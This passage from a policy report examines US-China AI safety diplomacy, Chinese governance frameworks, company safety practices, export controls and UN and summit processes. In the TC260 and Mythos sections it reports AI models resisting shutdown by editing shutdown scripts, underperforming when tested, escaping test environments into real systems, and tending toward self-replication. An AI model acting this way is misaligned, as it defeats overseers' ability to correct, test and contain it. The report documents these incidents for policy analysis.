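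The Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants knowledge of how to make them to spread, whereas each accuses the other of hacking. But much of the American expertise is secret. US nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, although the company is sharing its method for building nuclear safeguards with other developers. The two governments could compare such safeguards more easily than the tests behind them.

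### Too many agencies

The Asia Society argues that bureaucratic weakness may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. It says talks can fail because agencies are fragmented, even when both leaders want the talks to succeed. In both countries, the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results still belong to different bodies.

CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't stop a release. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Energy Department also help assess models. No agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model's abilities require a government review.

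China divides the work differently but has much the same problem. The CAC regulates online services, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the police and intelligence ministries deal with hacking. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank to direct any of them. CAISI has no obvious counterpart in China, because CnAISDA is a network that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

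The Medicare breach supports the argument, since even a friendly government needed nine days to get a message from one office to another. The refused call of February 2023 counts against it, because the offices and phone line existed and Beijing chose not to use them. Fragmentation probably hinders warnings mainly before they leave the sender's country, while mistrust hinders them mainly after they arrive.

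Some of the delay is also hard to blame on fragmentation. Each government could name one official without creating a new agency or agreeing on what counts as an incident. Ten weeks after the September summit, neither had announced a name. They may have exchanged names privately, but if they haven't, the channel hasn't been a priority.

### What each side could check

The receiver of a warning could compare it with local evidence, as the hospital's engineers would. The sender could check that the agent had stopped, and show the logs. But Beijing could not independently verify that the logs were complete, or that the US government had not known earlier. A year without a message would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that nobody had reported it.

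The US can check Chinese claims about testing more easily than China can check American ones. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download one and see whether its safeguards work as the developer says. China can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because their developers don't release the weights. Neither side can verify what the other's labs found before releasing a model, or what an unreleased model can do.

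A promise to stop development would be the hardest to verify. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the American firm Gladstone AI, expect that an AI accident will one day kill many people and lead Trump to ask Xi directly for a halt. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says no technology today can confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The incident channel could carry the request and the reply, but the US would still have to decide whether to believe the reply.

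## What Chinese rules and company practice show

Documents, dates and test results show that since 2021 China has clearly followed Western safety work in some cases and its own aims in others. Several important cases from the summer and autumn of 2026 fit both explanations.

### Three documents with Western models

| | Company commitments | Safety institute | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
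| Western date | May 2024, Seoul | November 2023, Britain and the United States | From September 2023: Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Chinese date | December 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Shared | Red-teaming, openness about models' limits, safety teams | A national counterpart for foreign institutes; concern about catastrophic risk | Danger thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research |
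| Different in China | No red lines; a clause on open-source models | A network of existing bodies | Written by a state laboratory and a consultancy for other developers |
| Later conduct | Few published results | Conferences and a revised pledge | Repeated tests of Chinese and foreign models |

The company commitments are the clearest case of copied wording. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to set red lines for dangerous abilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among them. Singer writes that the organisers had approached others too, so some Chinese companies probably knew the Seoul text when they signed a similar one in China seven months later.

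The Chinese organisers were an industry alliance and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry that also helps set technical standards. They had worked this way before, and the recommendations and pledge the alliance produced in 2019 and 2020 fed into China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The content of the 2024 commitments came largely from Seoul, but Chinese officials already knew how to turn such a pledge into regulation.

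In July 2025 the organisers reissued the commitments under CnAISDA's name. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, compares the two versions. Companies now promised to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings and to exchange good practice abroad. The organisers didn't define "frontier" risks, and they deleted the mention of agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls), although agents became one of Chinese regulators' main concerns within a year.

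Five more companies signed. Concordia adds them to the original 17, but AI Frontiers says DeepSeek and some others were absent from the second round.

The promises have led to little change that outsiders can see. CAICT collected 43 "common practices" from the companies, but Concordia found the descriptions too generic to show what any one company does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories, and 12 companies had published the safety policies they called for. None of the 12 was Chinese. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Several non-Chinese signatories hadn't published policies either.

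CnAISDA has the role of a foreign AI safety institute but does little of the same work. Britain and the United States created new government bodies to test models, while CnAISDA links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, as the Canadian and French institutes do. Its Chinese name means "network". AI Frontiers suggests that officials chose a coalition because a single institute would have forced them to choose one of several competing organisations.

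The Communist Party also had its own reason to create an AI safety body, since its leadership had called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024. Many observers expected a testing institute to follow, but CnAISDA turned out to be mainly for talking to foreigners. Its first large public activity after the Paris launch was a three-hour session on safety at the Shanghai conference, where an official from the state planning commission confirmed that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. Still, its launch alongside an international summit suggests that it followed a foreign model.

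The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI borrowed more of the substance. Their framework sets "red lines", which no model should cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. Chinese companies had left the red lines out of their pledge in December 2024. The framework included them seven months later, but no company had to sign it.

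Western company policies have much the same structure. METR found in 2024 that every policy it studied used thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But Anthropic and OpenAI write these policies for their own models, while the Shanghai framework is a guideline for others.

The laboratory has at least acted on it. It published the framework alongside tests of 18 leading models, none of which crossed a red line. In another 2025 study, its researchers put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when their computing resources were being cut. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, according to AI Safety in China. The laboratory updated its main assessment in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). This is the best evidence that following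 Western work has changed conduct in China, but it concerns a state laboratory, and nothing comparable has come from the companies that build the most capable Chinese models.

### Three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260 has issued its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, around China's annual cybersecurity week.

| Risk | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
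|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Adds behaviour already seen in models, and warns of self-improvement |
| Misuse | One of the risks of applying AI | Stronger wording | A separate section on cyberattacks |
| Labour | Vague and mild | A significant fall in demand for traditional labour | Keeps effects on society as a class of risk |

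The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment says it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark when overseeing AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Version 1.0 already covered loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* dates that version to 9 September 2024 and notes that it included frontier risks. At that point, it treated them as a distant possibility. It said nobody could rule out AI that would one day become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

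By version 3.0 (2026), TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* was describing incidents that had already happened. It lists models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. It attributes these cases to "industry reports" and names no company. The last case matches the Hugging Face break-in of two months earlier. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could exceed human foresight and control.

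Chinese regulators were clearly watching Western research and accidents. An official at the computer emergency centre that helped produce version 2.0 said the new version was meant to keep pace with international developments in AI safety, according to BABL AI's *China Releases Updated AI Safety Governance Framework to Balance Innovation and Risk*. It is much less clear that regulators copied any rule. Anyone who read about the Hugging Face break-in could have reached the same conclusion, and a Chinese event set the publication date. The passages on loss of control are consistent with both Western influence and independent concern, since the examples are largely foreign but the drafters had their own reasons to worry about them.

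Other parts of version 3.0 have no Western counterpart. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, lists topics missing from American documents, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

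The drafters also criticise both ways of releasing models. They say that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards in closed models, the kind most leading American companies release. They also say that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A framework meant only to defend Chinese industry would probably have left out the criticism of open-weight models.

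On misuse, the new section on cyberattacks describes attackers who need only give instructions in ordinary language, defences that fall behind, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It appeared five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which suggests that an American development prompted it. The section also has Chinese features, such as a warning that uneven AI development could upset the balance of cyber power between countries.

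Version 2.0 of the framework introduced five risk levels, based on where an AI system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The EU's AI Act also sorts AI by risk, but the number of levels probably came from China's own cybersecurity rules, which already sort computer systems into five levels.

Labour is the easiest of the three risks to explain. Version 2.0 gave employment more weight after the Wuhan robotaxi dispute, and stronger measures followed. On 23 October 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a draft policy on adapting to AI while protecting jobs. On 3 November a planning official promised better monitoring and early warning of job losses, according to *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

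On 29 September, six American companies had just signed commitments at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The commitments deal mainly with risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats and do not mention jobs or income, as Wang and Wu point out in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. China's labour measures therefore can't be copies of these commitments, and both their trigger and their timetable were domestic.

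### Rules that China wrote early

| Subject | Chinese rule | Nearest Western rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Issued at the end of 2021 | EU Digital Services Act, October 2022 |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | EU duties for general-purpose models, from August 2025 |
| Human-like AI | April 2026 | California's law on companion chatbots, October 2025 |

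In the first three cases, China had no finished Western law to copy. But the European Commission had published its proposals for both laws by April 2021, and Chinese drafters could have read them. So Sheehan's research into the rules' domestic origins is better evidence than the dates.

The CAC's draft rules on human-like AI are a weaker example. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots about two months before the CAC published its draft. Both governments were responding to worries about children and emotional dependence, and those worries spread along with the products. Without drafting records, nobody can say how much Chinese officials took from California's law.

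All these rules are binding, and in 2023 they delayed Chinese chatbots by months. No voluntary commitment has had as visible an effect on companies.

The rules also leave a gap where Western safety researchers see the most danger. They apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators may then inspect the model's training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. But publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. In 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars and company experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation is friendly to innovation because it exempts research and open-source releases. But they recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because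 of the risk of extreme misuse.

China is also acting early on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. TC260 has since published a guide to using agents safely and a draft guide to building them. It is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

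American labs supplied the best-known examples of agents escaping control, yet China may be the first country to write a mandatory standard in response. If it does, it will have drawn on Western evidence but not copied a Western rule, which makes it hard to give a single explanation for China's rules.

### The response to Mythos

Chinese specialists had recently been fairly relaxed about AI hacking. In late 2025, a few months before Mythos, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions tested seven leading models on realistic hacking tasks. The models completed some simple tasks, but none got past the kind of defences that real websites use. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice.

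The fullest official response was a September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named the American model Mythos as a danger to critical infrastructure. But he put political security first in his list of six AI risks, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed measures the party already favoured: stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

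Chinese companies changed their behaviour more visibly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and judged its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. When Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August, it held back the weights. Vetted security partners had two weeks to evaluate the model before everyone could download it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

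Z.ai presented the model as useful to defenders. It had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, and the company offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai had some evidence for this. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the platform used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models prevented them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control how people modified the weights once they were public.

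Z.ai's delay resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos, since both companies gave selected defenders a head start. But Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, while Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks. Z.ai seems to have borrowed only the part of the practice that was compatible with open weights.

Other causes are just as plausible. Between the two releases, agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry called in Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to its best models. Z.ai might have meant a short delay to reassure Chinese officials who were considering a longer one. The delay also gave the company two weeks of favourable publicity about security. Z.ai's internal discussions would show which of these mattered, but they aren't public.

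In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. By late October the company was limiting Kimi's use for cyber offence, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Earlier in October, the newsletter had reported that ByteDance had a new safety department.

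Both steps bring Chinese companies closer to American labs, which have long had safety teams and limits on hacking, but neither can be tied to a particular Western example. Chinese regulators were also demanding tighter control of agents that autumn, and a company that expects a mandatory standard has good reason to hire people who can meet it. ByteDance's department will be better evidence once it publishes test results or delays a product.

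### China's own export controls

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026). The ministry also discussed preventing companies from sending important training data abroad and blocking foreigners from downloading model weights. Overseas customers could still have used the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

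Beijing later announced draft controls. CNAS saw a possible shift away from open-weight models, but Concordia AI concluded in October that the controls did not mean the end of them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that China may regulate such models in tiers. This would presumably let it restrict the most dangerous models and leave the rest open.

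The discussions became public within weeks of Washington's decision to use export controls against two Anthropic models, and China may have taken the idea from that decision. But Beijing also had its own technology to protect, whether or not it was following the American example. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and a joint American and British evaluation found it roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier, according to Lawfare. This evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

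Beijing's next steps will depend on how it weighs safety against influence. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China, which sees open weights as strengthening China's geopolitical position. Trivium thinks only a major security incident would change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models.

### September's refusal to slow down

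In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei wrote that pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Beijing first responded on 14 September with the "fearmongering" remark, but took no position on any specific method of slowing down, as Zhao notes.

TC260 published version 3.0 the same day, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is very unlikely to have been a reply to an essay published only two days earlier. On 15 September the Foreign Ministry made a milder statement, calling for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and citing the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

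Beijing had thus accepted much of the Western description of the danger but rejected the proposed remedy. In version 3.0, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". Lee writes that the government also wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Slower frontier development wouldn't necessarily stop China from spreading existing models through its economy, but officials with those targets have little reason to support anything that sounds like delay.

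Supervision differs too. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and watch models while they train. TC260 advises developers to check safety during training but doesn't give outsiders a right to be present. Zhao thinks Amodei's proposal differs from China's existing inspections mainly in who gets access and when. American law doesn't require embedded evaluators either, so China isn't rejecting an established Western practice.

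### What tests of Chinese models found

In November 2025 CAICT, which helps run the companies' safety commitments, published test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. All three companies had promised a year earlier to test their models for dangers.

- Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- Of the outputs, 9.5% could have done real harm without any changes.
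- The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompts designed to get past their safeguards.
- When asked to rewrite code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk. To its credit, the think tank published these poor results for leading Chinese companies. The tests also show that a Chinese state body was checking for a danger that Western researchers stress. But in the same report, CAICT gave loss of control only a "medium-low" priority, because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely to arise soon. It also left out chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, although its president had warned about such misuse in July. CAICT observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with Chinese laws and values.

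Companies have similar priorities. Lee argues that a Chinese developer worries most about breaking content rules, because that can threaten its business immediately. According to Concordia figures quoted in The Korea Times, only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over roughly the year to mid-2026, though all ten had examples of such reports from American labs.

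Concordia AI also runs its own tests through a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scores the models on hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The first results showed that risks had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold.

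The May result fits the pattern in Chinese policy, which has addressed loss of control with strong language but fewer tests. It is still weak evidence about Chinese conduct because the trends cover American models too. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, and a change in its tests could account for some of the August jump.

Outside comparisons mostly favour American companies. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices. No Chinese company made the top three in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index Report*, although Z.ai had begun to share more about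 how it assesses risks.

In the latest grades, from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), three companies from three different countries failed: DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. xAI failed even though it had published a safety policy, as it promised at Seoul, so a Chinese company that copied such a policy might do no better.

DeepSeek's grade may also understate how much safety testing it does. Lee writes that the company reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If so, it has adopted part of the Western practice but not publication, which would let people in Washington see the testing.

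## Whether the UN, summits and unofficial talks can carry the work

The two governments held no bilateral AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026, but Americans and Chinese kept discussing AI in other settings. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that experts from both countries were due to discuss AI in Thailand within days of the Geneva meeting. Officials from both governments took part in AI summits in Paris and New Delhi. In October 2025, former officials and other experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, which included semiconductors on its agenda, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

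Contact of this kind clearly survives a break in official talks. It is less clear how much of the official work it can do.

### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March with China's support, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese one, adopted in July with American support, was on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

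Each government could support the other's text because it had to give up very little. The Chinese resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing can cite against export controls and Washington can ignore. China has since sought backing for its resolution in other groups. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic bloc whose members include China and Russia, welcomed it and endorsed a core role for the UN in decisions on AI, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

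The cooperation did not last. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a new scientific panel on AI, and the United States was one of the two countries that voted against. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Concordia AI noted that China had urged an early start for both bodies in an action plan issued at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

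The panel could still be useful to both governments. It has two American and two Chinese members, and Bessent has said he wants the two countries to agree on the main risks. A shared scientific summary would help, and neither government would have to negotiate it. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model, so it will mostly rely on what companies choose to publish.

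Some governments want something much stronger, an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. R. David Edelman kept hearing calls for one at a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. In their conversation from the conference, he and Hass discuss why this would be hard. National governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and Edelman expects international organisations to be even slower. Intergovernmental bodies also generally don't invite the private companies that build AI.

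The deeper obstacle is American policy. Kratsios has warned against letting even the dialogue with China drift toward global governance, and Trump's promise at Shenzhen of guardrails by "the two of us" leaves no place for the UN. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the trend fairly, and the divide was widening at the UN even as the two governments prepared to talk directly.

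### Who signed what

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each with a different host. A separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with warfare.

| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | Signed both government texts | Attended; signed neither |
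| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration was the summits' high point for safety. In it, the US and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. At Seoul, ministers took up the harder question of where to set thresholds for severe risks, and China didn't sign their statement. In Paris, the French hosts shifted the focus to inclusion and sustainability, which suited China better, while Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech.

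The United States and China again both signed the summit text in New Delhi, which was voluntary. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* argues that the contrast between Paris and New Delhi shows that American policy accepts voluntary coordination and rejects anything more. The joint signature, three months before the Beijing summit, shows that the two governments could still sign the same text during the gap, but there is little evidence that either did anything differently as a result.

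Of all the summit texts, the Seoul company commitments have had the clearest effect on China, although the Chinese government never signed them. Chinese companies reused much of the text seven months later. A summit can therefore spread a practice to a country whose government does not sign, provided that someone in that country wants to adopt it.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on military AI, a subject that the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 and the UN bodies created in 2025 leave out. At the first summit, both the United States and China endorsed a "call to action", which the Government of the Netherlands (2023) presented as a way to move responsible military use up the political agenda. But the United States also offered its own framework for military AI, while China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China,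 other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

Support has since fallen. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 document, including the United States but not China. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, and about a third of them endorsed the outcome that day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published later that month, reports 40 endorsements. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, and neither the United States nor China is among them.

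Rivalry between the US and China explains only part of this. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. RSIS also blames a delay of several months, which made the process lose momentum, and thinks the middle powers that founded it could keep it going without the US or China. The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored resolutions on military AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 and 2025. RSIS sees these as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more countries.

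An expert commission set up by the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions and a permanent forum for dialogue, but the A Coruña document contains neither. A 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons also met resistance. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the US and China, which had affirmed human control at Lima a year earlier.

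The 2024 summit in Seoul offers a closer comparison. Its document covered human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include the systems that advise a leader. China refused it. Two months later Xi accepted a sentence with Biden that covered only the decision itself. Beijing may have accepted this sentence because it was narrower, or because it prefers to make nuclear statements with Washington alone, where it gets something in return. Either way, the two governments agreed on a nuclear text bilaterally but not in the wider forums.

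### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body at the World AI Conference in July 2025, but China offered few details at first. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The next day, Xi Jinping opened that year's World AI Conference, which he had not previously attended in person, and called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

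Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Seven of them, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Most of the 37 members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any European Union country.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It had not settled its leadership when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) described its plans. Its priorities, in order, are training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's own work. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that at the conference China also promised 5,000 training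 places over five years.

The founding agreement lists safety as a general aim, but the three priorities include nothing like a test for dangerous capabilities or a duty to report accidents. WAICO also cannot keep the two governments in contact, because the United States is not a member. Its council can admit non-members as observers, so an American official could in principle attend, but an administration that voted against a UN panel of scientists is unlikely to send one.

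WAICO could affect the bilateral talks indirectly. If it helps Chinese models spread through its member countries, those countries will depend on Chinese developers' safeguards, and the United States will have more reason to discuss those safeguards with Beijing.

### Two readings of China's preference for the UN

Chinese officials say that every country should have a say in rules for a technology that will affect them all. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) presents WAICO as strengthening the voice of developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case in Shanghai, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The argument is a good one, because the Seoul leaders' declaration had ten national signatories and the EU, and most of the world had no part in writing it. In DigiChina's *Forum*,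 a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Johanna Costigan points out that most countries have no frontier lab, so China's promise to include them probably matters to them even if Washington dismisses it.

Critics think China is looking for a friendlier forum. In the General Assembly each country has one vote, and China has many supporters among developing countries. Intergovernmental bodies also exclude companies, including the American labs, which know the most about frontier models and would be awkward to contradict. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the same collection, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She doubts that it will have real traction until a broader range of countries signs up, since China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not done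 especially well.

China's behaviour when the UN asks something of it can help decide between the readings. In 2023 China wanted the UN to handle military AI, but two years later it did not support a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear decisions. That is evidence for the critics, although the United States did not support the resolution either, and China may have objected to the drafting. Beijing also put its new organisation in Shanghai and outside the UN system, where the government will have more influence over staff and agenda than it would in Geneva.

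The two motives can coexist. A developing country that wants cheap models and training benefits from WAICO, whatever China gains from providing them. Not all members have chosen a side. Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal belong to WAICO and also endorsed the A Coruña document that China declined. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards. The first technical standards WAICO recommends, and who drafted them, should give some indication.

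China prefers forums that the United States rejects, so if the bilateral talks broke down, there would be few official places left where both countries would take part in serious work on AI safety.

### From unofficial talks to official texts

Unofficial talks have been steadier. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has met since October 2019, through two changes of American president and the whole gap in official talks. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, had led the American delegation for a couple of years by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). Edelman says the dialogue's value lies partly in giving both governments "total deniability", since they can take up an idea or drop it. Officials also lack the time to spend 100 hours on a single question.

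The effects of unofficial talks are hard to measure because the talks are deniable, and a government that adopts an idea doesn't need to say where it came from. The best evidence comes from people who saw both the unofficial and official talks. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. She told NPR that American officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas about how military contacts could resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took those ideas into formal negotiations (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). This is a clear case of an unofficial channel helping to restart an official one, although the subject wasn't AI and the ideas came from the US government.

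On AI, the strongest claim that unofficial talks made a difference concerns the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. He was in a position to know what the experts had discussed, but he was describing the success of his own project. After those same years of dialogue, Beijing had still not accepted the REAIM text in September 2024. The talks probably gave officials familiar language to use once both leaders wanted a statement, but they don't explain why Xi agreed to one in November.

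The evidence that unofficial talks led to the incident channel is weaker. Concordia AI reported that it held a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later the two presidents agreed on a channel. American researchers had also proposed hotlines in print. No official has credited the workshop's organisers or the researchers, and news reports trace the proposal to the American negotiators. The evidence shows only that the idea was circulating before Bessent took it up.

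The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists, mainly from China and the West. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants listed red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers. Six months later, TC260 warned in its first framework that future AI might copy itself and seek power. The overlap may reflect the meeting's influence, but Western researchers had written about these dangers for years, so the Chinese drafters could have learned of them elsewhere.

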